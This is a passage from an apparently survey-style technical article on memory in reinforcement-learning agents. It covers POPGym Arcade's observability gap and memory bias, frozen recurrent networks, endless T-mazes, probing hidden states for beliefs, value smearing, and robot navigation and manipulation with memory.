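*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* makes a more direct comparison by training the same recurrent agent on two versions of a game with identical rules, actions and image sizes. In BattleShip, for example, the visible version shows every past hit and miss, while the hidden version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. The benchmark has ten games, each with three levels of difficulty. The main experiments trained seven memory models with PQN, a form of Q-learning without replay, using five seeds each.

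The paper defines two quantities. Let $J(f,\mathcal{M})$ be the average return of an agent with memory model $f$ when the state is visible, $J(f,\mathcal{P})$ its return when the state is hidden, and $J(\mathcal{M})$ the return of an agent without memory when the state is visible. Then

$$\text{Observability Gap} = J(f,\mathcal{M}) - J(f,\mathcal{P})$$

$$\text{Memory Bias} = J(f,\mathcal{M}) - J(\mathcal{M})$$

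The gap is what the agent loses when the game hides its state. The bias is what the agent gains or loses by having a memory it does not need. Rearranging the two definitions gives

$$J(f,\mathcal{P}) = J(\mathcal{M}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

Most studies report only the left side, so they cannot distinguish a model that remembers well from one that is simply easier to train.

Two of the seven models illustrate this. The gated delta network (GDN) is a linear recurrent network that can erase part of its memory as it writes something new. MinGRU is a GRU simplified so that its gates depend only on the current input, which allows parallel training. They had nearly equal average returns on the hidden games, 0.469 for GDN and 0.471 for MinGRU. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, which raised its return relative to MinGRU's, but its bias was 0.091 more negative, which lowered it. Together these effects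 give a difference of −0.001, which matches the reported difference of −0.002 to within rounding.

The paper concludes that GDN is better at recovering the hidden state but has other disadvantages that cancel this out. The returns for individual games support this only in part. These are raw returns, averaged over the three levels of difficulty:

| Game | GDN, state shown | GDN, state hidden | MinGRU, state shown | MinGRU, state hidden |
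|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Navigator | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

In CartPole, GDN and MinGRU both play well when they can see the state, but GDN's performance drops much less when the state is hidden. This is good evidence that GDN has better memory. In Navigator, GDN also has the smaller gap between the two versions, but only because it plays badly in both. MinGRU has a gap of 0.36 even though it plays the hidden version much better than GDN does. An agent that learns nothing has a gap of zero, so a small gap is evidence of better memory only if the agent also plays well when the state is visible.

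In tests on BattleShip and MineSweeper with three seeds, adding recurrent layers tended to worsen the bias, while enlarging the recurrent state tended to reduce the gap. A larger memory can store more but is harder to train, so the best size depends on how much of the task is hidden from the agent.

### Every model had a negative bias

When the state was visible, all seven models with memory did worse, averaged over all the games, than a network without memory. The same disadvantage appeared when the experiments used PPO on the easiest level of each game, and when they used DQN with replay on three games. This is surprising because the networks had a connection that bypassed the memory, so in principle they could have learned to ignore it. One possible cause is that trained networks keep responding to old observations that no longer matter.

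The averages exaggerate the problem for some models. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) had the best overall return, and its raw scores look like this beside those of the memoryless network:

| Game | No memory, state shown | LRU, state shown | No memory, state hidden | LRU, state hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEncode | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BattleShip | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Breakout | 0.77 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.48 |
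| CartPole | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CountRecall | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| MineSweeper | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Navigator | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| NoisyPole | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Skittles | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Tetris | −0.34 | −0.98 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

When the state was hidden, the LRU did better than the memoryless network on eight of the ten games, often by a wide margin. When the state was visible, the two were close on most games. The exception was Tetris, where all seven memory models scored close to −1 in both versions and the memoryless network did clearly better. On these raw scores, the LRU's average bias is about −0.04, but without Tetris it is +0.02.

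For other models, the penalty is more general. With Tetris excluded, the average bias is still about −0.06 for MinGRU and −0.24 for GDN. Memory can therefore hurt an agent that does not need it, but how much depends heavily on the model and the game.

### Why did the LSTM help R2D2?

A negative bias seems to conflict with the R2D2 ablation. Removing the LSTM cut the median score by more than two-thirds, even though the ablation used games where four frames show nearly everything. Several design differences could explain this.

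The most obvious difference between the two benchmarks is that four Atari frames can still leave out a little relevant information, whereas the visible games in POPGym Arcade hide none by construction, so memory has no information to add. The benchmarks also measure success differently. Returns in POPGym Arcade cannot exceed 1, and a memoryless network already scores 0.97 on visible CartPole. Many Atari games have no practical limit on the score, so a small advantage has much more room to show.

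The amount of training probably differed too. R2D2 trained on 20 billion frames per game, or roughly five billion decisions, while Wang and colleagues, who later used four of the POPGym Arcade games, trained for 20 million steps. IMPALA's LSTM also took its overall lead on Atari late in training, so a short experiment might show the difficulty of training a memory but end before the benefits appear.

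The feed-forward agents were also trained differently. R2D2's long replayed sequences probably handicapped the version without an LSTM, whereas PQN trains on fresh experience. Finally, the LSTM that R2D2 used was not among the seven memory models. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The first factor and the last two would each be easy to test by training an R2D2-style agent on the visible POPGym Arcade games.

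### Transformers and linear recurrent networks

How an LSTM or GRU compares with a Transformer or a linear recurrent network depends on the task, and the results are very sensitive to the setup.

In POPGym Arcade, the standard Transformer did poorly even with the state visible, averaging a return of −0.34 on Breakout while the memoryless network scored 0.77. But unlike the recurrent models, this Transformer could not carry information from one stretch of training experience to the next, which put it at a disadvantage in long games. The Transformer-XL in POBAX could, and it outperformed the memoryless agent throughout that benchmark. The POPGym Arcade paper warns against using its results to pick the best memory model, because it matched models by the size of their recurrent state. Matching them by number of weights or training time might have changed the ranking.

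*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) shows how easily the order can change. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen trained five kinds of recurrent memory with PPO, using ten seeds each. In one task, MysteryPath, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. Any step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must find the path by trial and error and remember what it has found. They ran the task with and without a small bonus reward for novel observations.

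| Memory | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% |
| Gated delta network | 17% | 63% |
| None | 6% | 0% |

The five memories performed almost equally without the exploration bonus, but with it the gated delta network succeeded more than three times as often as the GRU. A better memory helped only once the agents explored enough to find the path, because until then they had nothing useful to remember. The memoryless agent did worse with the bonus because it explored more but could not use what it found.

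Exploration does not explain all of the difference between the memories. When Malegaonkar and colleagues replaced the bonus with a direct reward for each step of progress along the path, RetNet, whose linear memory fades at fixed rates, reached 75%. The gated delta network reached 67% and the GRU only 31%.

The architectures ranked differently on other tasks. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it until a distant junction. The GRU, the LSTM and RetNet all did no better than chance without the bonus, but improved by 42 to 48 percentage points with it. In another, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. The GRU and LSTM learned this task, the gated delta network stalled at 30 to 40%, and RetNet and Mamba-2 failed. All the agents used the same training settings, so some of these failures might disappear with separate tuning.

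Tuning is a concern in the opposite direction in Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*. They replaced the GRU in POBAX's recurrent agent with a network whose memory consists of complex numbers:

$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(U h_t + V x_t)$$

The matrix $U$ is unitary, so multiplying by it rotates the memory without changing its length. Repeated multiplication therefore cannot shrink or amplify old information, although the function $\sigma$ can still shrink it.

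With five seeds per task, the new network reached about twice the GRU's return on the smaller version of RockSample. The two were about equal on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, when its positions were hidden. They also did equally well in a T-maze with a 75-step corridor, where one would expect a memory that does not fade to help most.

Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tuned the new networks and trained them on stretches of 256 steps, but kept the original POBAX settings for the GRU. They could not reproduce the earlier results on Crafter, the survival game where their own method showed its largest gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the settings rather than the networks. POBAX was meant to reduce this kind of confounding, but sharing a benchmark does not remove it.

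### Does the memory need training?

A recurrent Q-network is meant to learn what to remember. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how much this learning matters by leaving the recurrent weights at their random starting values. They trained everything else, including the layer before the memory, the layers that turn its contents into Q-values and, for games played from images, the convolutional layers. This left about 30% of the weights trainable in the GRU network and 39% in the LRU network.

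A random memory can still hold useful information. Starting from an empty memory, the LRU's update adds up to

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Lambda^k B\, o_{t-k}$$

where $B$ mixes the observations and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with sizes below 1. Each memory value is a fading sum of past observations, much like a memory trace. Different values fade and rotate at different rates, so together they preserve a good deal about what happened and when. The trained layers only have to learn how to extract it. But the rates have to be suitable from the start, because training cannot slow down a value that fades too quickly.

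Wang and colleagues first measured recall in a task where the agent sees one bit, then a run of zeros, and must then report the bit. They used five seeds and doubled the delay from one test to the next. The trained LRU was always right at delays of up to 512 steps, and the frozen LRU at up to 256. The longest tested delay at which the GRU was always right was 128 steps, whether it was trained or frozen.

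They then trained the networks with PQN on 18 POPGym settings, made up of six tasks at three levels of difficulty, using ten seeds.

| Memory | Average return, trained | Average return, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.458 | 0.464 |
| GRU | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| None | −0.01 | – |

The frozen GRU achieved 88.7% of the trained GRU's return, and the frozen LRU did slightly better than the trained LRU. Both frozen networks far outperformed the network without memory. So in these tasks, most of the benefit of recurrence comes from having a memory rather than from learning how to update it.

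The difference of 0.006 between the two LRUs is too small to be meaningful. The frozen LRU scored 0.32 higher on the middle level of a task where the agent must keep repeating the first item it saw, but results there varied by more than that between seeds. It scored 0.17 lower on the hardest level of a task where the agent must recall an item from several steps earlier. Three of the 18 settings also provide no evidence about memory, since every network, including the memoryless one, scored about 0.5 on them.

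The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because Wang and colleagues used different learning rates for the trained, frozen and memoryless networks. With better settings, the trained networks might have outperformed the frozen ones, since they can represent everything that the frozen ones can. The experiment does show that leaving the recurrent weights untrained reduces performance little on tasks like these, either because training them is hard or because it is unnecessary.

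The agents still learned a lot about using their memory. The trainable layer before the recurrent part can influence what the network stores by amplifying some features and suppressing others. A small trainable layer, which Wang and colleagues call a mixer, also followed each of the two recurrent layers. Freezing the mixers as well reduced the frozen LRU's return from 0.464 to 0.392 and the frozen GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341.

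The results were similar in other settings. On simulated bodies with positions or velocities hidden, the frozen networks reached 95% of the trained networks' return with an LRU and 92% with a GRU. On the partially observable versions of four POPGym Arcade games, the frozen LRU scored 0.694 against 0.624 for the trained one, and the frozen GRU scored 0.643 against 0.676. Because these games are played from images, the scores also show that a network can learn useful visual features by backpropagating through a memory whose weights never change.

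Counting may be harder for a frozen memory. In 2023, Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj found that agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on three tasks that involved accumulating evidence or counting events. One reason may be that older events fade from memory. If a memory value keeps 99% of its contents per step, an event from 100 steps ago contributes only 37% as much as a new one, so three old events could look like one recent event. The newer experiments by Wang and colleagues don't settle whether counting is harder. Wang and colleagues left out POPGym's own counting task because its implementation had bugs, but included CountRecall, the version played from images. Scores on CountRecall fluctuated during training, but the frozen and trained networks ended up at similar levels.

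### Replacing old information

Remembering a cue for 256 steps is of little use if the agent cannot discard it once it becomes wrong. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discard old cues, using an endless version of the T-maze. The agent walks through a series of corridors, and a new sign at the start of each one shows which way to turn at the end, regardless of earlier signs. With a single corridor, the task is an ordinary T-maze.

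They trained PPO agents with an LSTM and three newer kinds of memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps a set of traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and learns which entries to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a Transformer with added gates. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes every turn correctly, so guessing succeeds half the time with one corridor and about once in 1,000 attempts with ten. In these results, corridors are either always ten steps long or vary randomly between one and ten:

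| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 | Fixed | 83% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | Random | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 24% |
| 10 | Random | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

FFM and SHM could remember a single sign well, but both failed completely with ten corridors of random length, while the LSTM made every turn correctly. GTrXL's failure is weaker evidence about its ability to replace old information, because it could not reliably solve even one corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that GTrXL learns badly when rewards are rare.

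Random corridor lengths are hard for a fading memory because a single decay rate cannot suit both short and long corridors. Suppose that one trace stores "left" as −1 and "right" as +1 and multiplies its contents by $\lambda$ at every step. The latest signal must outweigh all the earlier ones combined. If every corridor takes ten steps, $\lambda^{10}$ must be below ½, so $\lambda$ can be as high as 0.93, and nearly half of the latest signal remains at the junction. But if several one-step corridors can follow one another, $\lambda$ must be below ½, and less than a thousandth of the signal remains after a ten-step corridor. FFM has many traces with different rates and could in principle combine them, but the right combination depends on the lengths of the recent corridors.

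A forget gate avoids this conflict because it can stay near 1 while the agent walks and drop to 0 when a new sign appears, whatever the length of the corridor. The same one-bit rule solves both the ordinary T-maze and the endless one. A linear memory with fixed weights cannot implement this rule exactly, because it multiplies its old contents by the same numbers whether or not there is a new sign.

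Shchendrigin and colleagues tested how much gates matter by comparing the LSTM with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates. The plain network succeeded in only a few of the tests with new numbers or lengths of corridors. The GRU did much better, and the LSTM performed best when the lengths changed.

These results are less certain than ten runs per setting, the number the paper describes, should make them. The paper reports a standard error of 31 percentage points for the LSTM with five fixed corridors of ten steps. Ten success rates between 0 and 100% cannot have a standard error above about 17 points, and 31 is possible only with three runs or fewer. The LSTM's success with random lengths is still convincing, since it reached at least 98% in all eight settings.

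The experiment also suggests a limit of frozen networks. The gates of a frozen GRU have random, fixed weights, so training cannot directly teach them to open when a sign appears. The trainable layer in front of the GRU might compensate by sending the gates a strong enough signal. Wang and colleagues did not test a task like the endless T-maze, so it remains possible that agents can store information in an untrained memory but need a trained one to replace it reliably.

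In a second task, Color-Cubes, the agent has to find cubes of given colours on a small grid. Some cubes jump to new positions, and the agent sees their colours only at certain moments. With one cube and one target, agents with the three newer memories always succeeded, while the LSTM agent succeeded only 52% of the time. This reverses their order in the endless T-maze. With three cubes and three targets in succession, all the agents scored zero. They may have been unable to keep their memories up to date, or they may never have learned to carry out such a long task at all. Training an agent that can always see the colours would show which explanation is right.

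## What trained networks keep in their hidden state

An agent that turns correctly at the end of a long corridor must have stored something about the sign, but its score does not show what else its hidden state contains. A recurrent Q-network's memory update has the same form as the belief update, so training might lead the network to compute something like a belief, even though the Q-learning error contains no belief term.

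### DRQN with frames hidden and shown

Hausknecht and Stone tested whether DRQN can follow a game of Pong while the screen is blank. They let a network trained with flicker play ten flickering games and recorded the output of its LSTM at every step. They then ran the same network over the same ten games with every frame visible. If the LSTM can infer what is happening behind a blank screen, its activations should be similar in both cases. They measured the distance between two sets of activations $u$ and $v$ as

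$$E(u,v) = \frac{1}{2|u|}\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2$$

where $|u|$ is the number of units, 512 in both DRQN's LSTM and the layer they used for comparison in the ten-frame DQN.

DRQN's activations stayed much closer to their full-view values than DQN's did. This comparison alone means little, because an LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so $E$ cannot exceed 2, while DQN's activations have no upper limit. Hausknecht and Stone therefore divided the distance by how far the activations had moved since the last visible frame. With $h^O_t$ for the activations under flicker, $h^S_t$ for those with every frame shown, and $A_i$ for the set of steps at which the last $i$ frames were blank,

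$$\text{loss ratio}_i = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{t \in A_i} \frac{E(h^S_t,\, h^O_t)}{E(h^O_t,\, h^O_{t-i})}$$

A network that inferred the game perfectly would have a ratio of 0. One that kept its old activations unchanged would have a denominator of 0 and an infinite ratio, unless the full-view activations had not changed either. DRQN had a lower ratio than DQN for every number of blank frames, but its ratio was still roughly 1, meaning its activations were about as far from their full-view values as from their values at the last visible frame. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that DRQN neither fully infers the hidden game nor fully preserves its past activations.

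For a single unit, a ratio of 1 would mean that the activation had moved halfway to its full-view value. With 512 units, the same ratio could also mean that the activations had moved in an unrelated direction. Some distance is unavoidable, because even an exact belief would be less certain after five blank frames than after five visible ones. A fairer reference would be the correct belief given the same blank frames, but computing it requires a model of the game.

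### Mutual information with the belief

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) compares the hidden state with the belief in tasks simple enough that the belief can be calculated for any history from the known transition and observation functions. The recurrent Q-networks were trained with the DRQN method, with the previous action added to the input, and never received the belief.

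They measured how much the hidden state $h$ reveals about the belief $b$ by their mutual information:

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief is 0 if the two are independent. One bit is enough to tell which of two equally likely signs the agent saw. To estimate the mutual information, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a separate neural network to distinguish matching pairs of hidden state and belief from mismatched ones, which gives a lower bound on the true value.

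The tasks were T-mazes and Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses hilly terrain and senses only its altitude, with noise. In a harder version of Mountain Hike, the agent also does not know which way it is facing. Five kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM and GRU, trained four times on each task. Mutual information rose during training, and so did the return:

| Task | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
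|---|---|---|
| T-maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, corridor of 50, some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown heading | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing different networks at the same stage of training gives better evidence. Networks with higher returns generally had more information about the belief, and the LSTM, which performed poorly in the T-mazes, had less.

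In the T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 102 non-terminal states (51 positions for each of two possible signs), so the belief carries at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

This is far more information than the agent needs to act, since it only has to keep walking until it sees the junction and then use the one bit from the sign. But the Q-values depend on how far away the reward is. With a reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the correct value rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, so tracking position helps a network learn Q-values. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that a Q-function usually requires a richer summary than the optimal policy does. The total can also be misleading, because a network that encoded its position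 perfectly but did not retain the sign would have 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, along with noisy readings of them. As a GRU network trained, its hidden state gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. This supports Bakker's suggestion that such networks may resolve only the facts that affect reward. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

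### Predicting value without a full belief

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) found that a network can predict value well without representing the full belief. They trained GRU networks on simulations of mouse experiments in which an odour signals that a reward will probably arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials have no reward, so the longer the wait, the more likely it is that none is coming. The networks predicted future reward but chose no actions.

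A linear decoder is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to match a known quantity. When applied to the 50 units of a network trained on this version, it could recover 67% of the variance in the belief. It could already recover 41% before training, which fits the finding that frozen random networks can serve as useful memories. Networks with only two units also learned to predict value accurately, even in a task with 25 hidden states, but much less of the belief could be recovered from their activations.

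Changes in the hidden state over time distinguished trained networks from untrained ones more reliably. A correct belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, because the reward may come late. All the trained 50-unit networks showed this pattern, and the untrained ones did not. Networks that had been trained with missing rewards also returned to their resting state sooner after an unrewarded odour than any network that had not. Decoding at single moments would not have shown this difference in how the networks update their memory.

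### Maps in agents that cannot see

A belief about a building would have to cover its layout as well as the agent's position. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained blind agents to reach a given location in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their position and heading relative to the start, and their only memory was an LSTM. They learned by a policy-gradient method rather than Q-learning, but they also needed memory to make up for partial observations.

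The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never been in. Wijmans and colleagues restricted the trained agents' memory to the last $k$ steps, much as Kapturowski and colleagues did with R2D2. With $k = 1$, the agents almost always failed, and performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000. An unfamiliar hidden state could explain part of the drop in performance, as it could for R2D2. But agents trained from the start with a memory of 256 steps also fell short of those with unlimited memory, so the older observations were probably useful.

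To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the LSTM's final hidden state. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the hidden state came from an untrained LSTM that had followed the same path. The trained agent's memory therefore held information about the layout, but the decoder supplied some of the map itself. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor, which it could have learned to do from other houses.

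They also transplanted the memory into a second agent, which started with the first agent's final hidden state and had to make the same journey. The second agent's path efficiency, a score that compares successful paths with the shortest possible route, was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower, so the contents of the memory account for about 13 of the 22 points gained. The transplant helped just as much on the return journey, which would be surprising if the memory held only a list of moves to repeat. Because the second agent had trained with such memories, the experiment shows that a policy can learn to use the information, but not that the first agent used it the same way.

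The maps were selective. Decoders reconstructed the agent's past positions less accurately on detours that looped back on themselves, which are of little use for reaching the goal. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of decodable maps in agents with a depth camera, and they suspect that sighted agents can solve the task in simpler ways. Learning to navigate therefore does not always produce a map, and what an agent stores may depend on what information its sensors do not provide.

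### Information that the policy does not use

A decoder that recovers information from the hidden state shows that the information is there, but the policy may not use it or may be unable to extract it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that a decoder's accuracy reflects both what the network encodes and what the decoder can learn. For example, if the hidden state only listed the last ten observations, a powerful decoder could learn to calculate a belief from them, even though the network had never done so. Mutual information has the same limitation because it counts any statistical dependence, however hard it would be for the policy to use.

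Even a linear decoder can find information that plays no part in a network's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small Transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ordinary linear decoder recovered the belief about these states almost perfectly. But when they changed the activations so that the decoder would output a different belief, the Transformer's predictions barely changed.

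The cause lies in how such decoders assign weights. Along each independent direction in which the activations vary, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the activations} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, equal to 0 for an ordinary decoder. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of 10⁻⁷. The ordinary decoder gives them weights of 0.1 and 10, so it relies mainly on a direction that hardly varies and that the network may not use at all. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.098 and 0.000001.

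With a suitable penalty, the decoder's error was about 40 times larger, but editing the activations along its directions changed the predictions to match the new belief almost exactly. The Transformer therefore used a belief-like representation that the more accurate decoder did not find.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran a similar test on recurrent agents (GRUs trained with PPO). Each task is a small machine whose hidden state updates with every symbol. The agent sees all the symbols, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward if the machine finishes in an accepted state. In one task, the agent has to make the total number of 1s even. The symbols always determine the state, and a GRU trained directly to report the state could do so perfectly on the main tasks.

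Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated machines and used a linear decoder to try to recover each machine's state from the trained agent. The decoder did poorly on 106 machines, and only two of the agents trained on these came within 15% of the best possible success rate, so high reward without a decodable state was rare. Agents more often did poorly despite a decodable state, falling more than 15% short of the best possible rate on 21 of the other 47 machines.

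To test whether agents used the decoded state, Allchin edited the hidden state to encode a different state and checked whether the agents switched to the action appropriate to that state. In a task where the sequence had to end in 101, agents made this switch in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run. Random edits of the same size produced the expected action 4% to 7% of the time. In two of the five runs, targeted edits worked no better than random ones.

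In those two runs, the policy may have ignored information that its hidden state contained. But the result from Emneby and colleagues suggests that the decoder may instead have found the wrong direction, and the policy read the state from somewhere else. Because a failed edit is consistent with both explanations, only a successful one is good evidence about whether a policy uses the information.

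### Value smearing

Measuring gradients avoids the need to choose what to decode. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* measures how much a tiny change to each past image would alter the current Q-values, by backpropagating from those Q-values through the memory to the pixels. For an episode that has reached step $n$, the share belonging to the observation at step $t$ is

$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \left\lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \right\rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \left\lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a) \right\rVert_1}$$

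where $Q_n(a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ at step $n$, and the double bars add up the absolute gradients over all the pixels. If the gradients for three observations have sizes 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. Rescaling every episode to the same length and averaging the shares gives the recall density, which shows how strongly each part of an episode influences the Q-values at its end.

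In the benchmark's fully visible games, the correct Q-values depend only on the current screen, so the last observation should have a share of 100%. But observations from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every game, which the paper calls value smearing. It occurred with all the memory models, in agents trained with PPO and with DQN, and in a test on CartPole where the network had to predict only the immediate reward.

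Morad and colleagues had seen the same kind of dependence on old observations. This dependence could also help explain why R2D2 played Ms. Pac-Man worse when Kapturowski and colleagues cut its history.

Recall density measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as use. Because it consists of shares, it does not show how much the old observations change the Q-values. It also considers only tiny changes to the pixels, many of which would never occur in a real game. It can miss information that the policy uses. Suppose an LSTM stores the sign in a T-maze by pushing a cell to one of two extreme values. A slight change to the image of the sign would hardly affect the cell, so the gradient would be close to zero, yet replacing "left" with "right" would reverse the agent's turn.

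### One bad frame

Larger changes to the input show whether smearing can affect an agent's choices. The POPGym Arcade paper took recorded episodes, added noise to a single frame, and tracked how far each action's Q-value was from the average across actions at later steps. Subtracting the average removes changes that raise or lower all the Q-values equally, which cannot affect which action the agent prefers.

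One noisy frame could change the preferred action many steps later, an effect the paper calls contamination of the recurrent state. In CartPole, with an LRU as the memory, this could still happen after 50 and even 100 steps. Agents trained with PPO and DQN were also vulnerable.

The convolutional layers might have caused this, since they had never processed such noise. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the first few observations of an episode and left the images intact. The shuffling also changed later Q-values, including in BattleShip and MineSweeper with an LRU. A Transformer showed the same effect in CartPole, so the problem is not limited to recurrent networks.

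These tests replayed recorded episodes, so they measured changes in action preference, not lost reward. In CartPole, either action is often acceptable while the pole is nearly upright, so a different choice at one step may not reduce the reward. The paper also doesn't prove that smearing is why memory lowered scores in the fully visible games.

An exact belief would not have this weakness in a fully visible game, because the next clean frame would reveal the state and remove the error. A learned memory is not guaranteed to correct itself this way. It is trained to produce accurate Q-values on the histories it encounters, and a history with a corrupted frame may be unlike any of them. DRQN handled blank frames in flickering Pong after training on them, so training with occasional noise might teach an agent to ignore it.

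## Recurrence in navigation, occlusion and other sensing tasks

Roboticists dealt with partial observability long before recurrent Q-networks. In the 1990s, several research groups had their robots compute a belief about their own position to cope with junctions that look alike. On real sensing tasks, the alternatives to a learned memory therefore include both a policy with no memory and a hand-designed estimate of the hidden state.

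### Robots that compute where they are

In *Acting Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) treated mobile-robot navigation as a POMDP. Computing the optimal policy is intractable in general, so they compared several simpler rules for choosing actions, both in simulation and on a robot. In *Xavier*, Koenig and Simmons (1998) described another robot that kept a probability distribution over its position and heading. Its model allowed for errors in movement and sensing, and for an approximate map.

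The simplest rule is to act as if the most probable position were correct. Brooks (2007), in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, warns that this can cause serious errors when the robot is very uncertain. *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* gives the planner one more number, the entropy of the belief. For a finite set of positions $s$, this is

$$H = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

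The entropy of the robot's position on the four-cell ring was 2 bits with no information and 0.94 bits after the robot read "door" and then "wall". A planner that can predict this entropy along each route may choose a longer route past recognisable landmarks because the robot is less likely to get lost on it.

Entropy does not show what the robot is uncertain about. A belief split equally between two neighbouring rooms has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a belief split equally between two floors, but only in the second case does the robot need to check the floor number beside the lift. The full belief contains this information, but a planner that uses the full belief faces the computational problem that Cassandra and colleagues encountered.

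All these methods need a map and a model of the sensors. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained had neither, but they always received their exact position relative to the start, which a real robot has to estimate.

### Hidden objects and failed attempts

A closed drawer hides its contents from a robot arm, just as a parked van hides a pedestrian from a driver. The drawer's contents usually stay where they are, so the robot needs a record of which drawers it has already opened rather than a prediction of motion.

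*Remember what you did?* (2026) tests an LSTM memory on tasks of this kind. Its method, CAMP, learns by imitating demonstrations, without rewards or Q-values. At each step, the LSTM reads an image from a fixed camera, the arm's position and the last action. It first learns to reconstruct the robot's past movements in a compressed form that keeps only their broad shape. A second network then learns to choose actions from the current camera images, the arm's position and a code derived from the LSTM's hidden state. The code has only 128 possible values, so at any moment it gives the second network at most seven bits about the past.

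The comparison policy, Diffusion Policy, has the same action network without the memory. In simulation, both had to push T-shaped blocks around a flat surface. These are the success rates over 50 attempts per task:

| Task | What the current view leaves out | No memory | LSTM memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to a goal | Nothing | 94% | 98% |
| Push a block to three goals, once each | Which goals are done | 56% | 94% |
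| Swap two blocks | Where each block started | 74% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks, starting places shuffled | Where each block started | 48% | 92% |
| Find the one track with low friction | Which tracks have failed | 62% | 90% |

The difference is two attempts out of 50 on the first task and between 10 and 22 on the others. Since the movements and physics are much the same across the tasks, this pattern is good evidence that the memory helps by supplying missing information. Extra demonstrations did not make up for the lack of memory. On the three-goal task, CAMP's success rate rose from 42% with 80 demonstrations to 94% with 320, whereas the memoryless policy's fluctuated between 26% and 56% with no upward trend.

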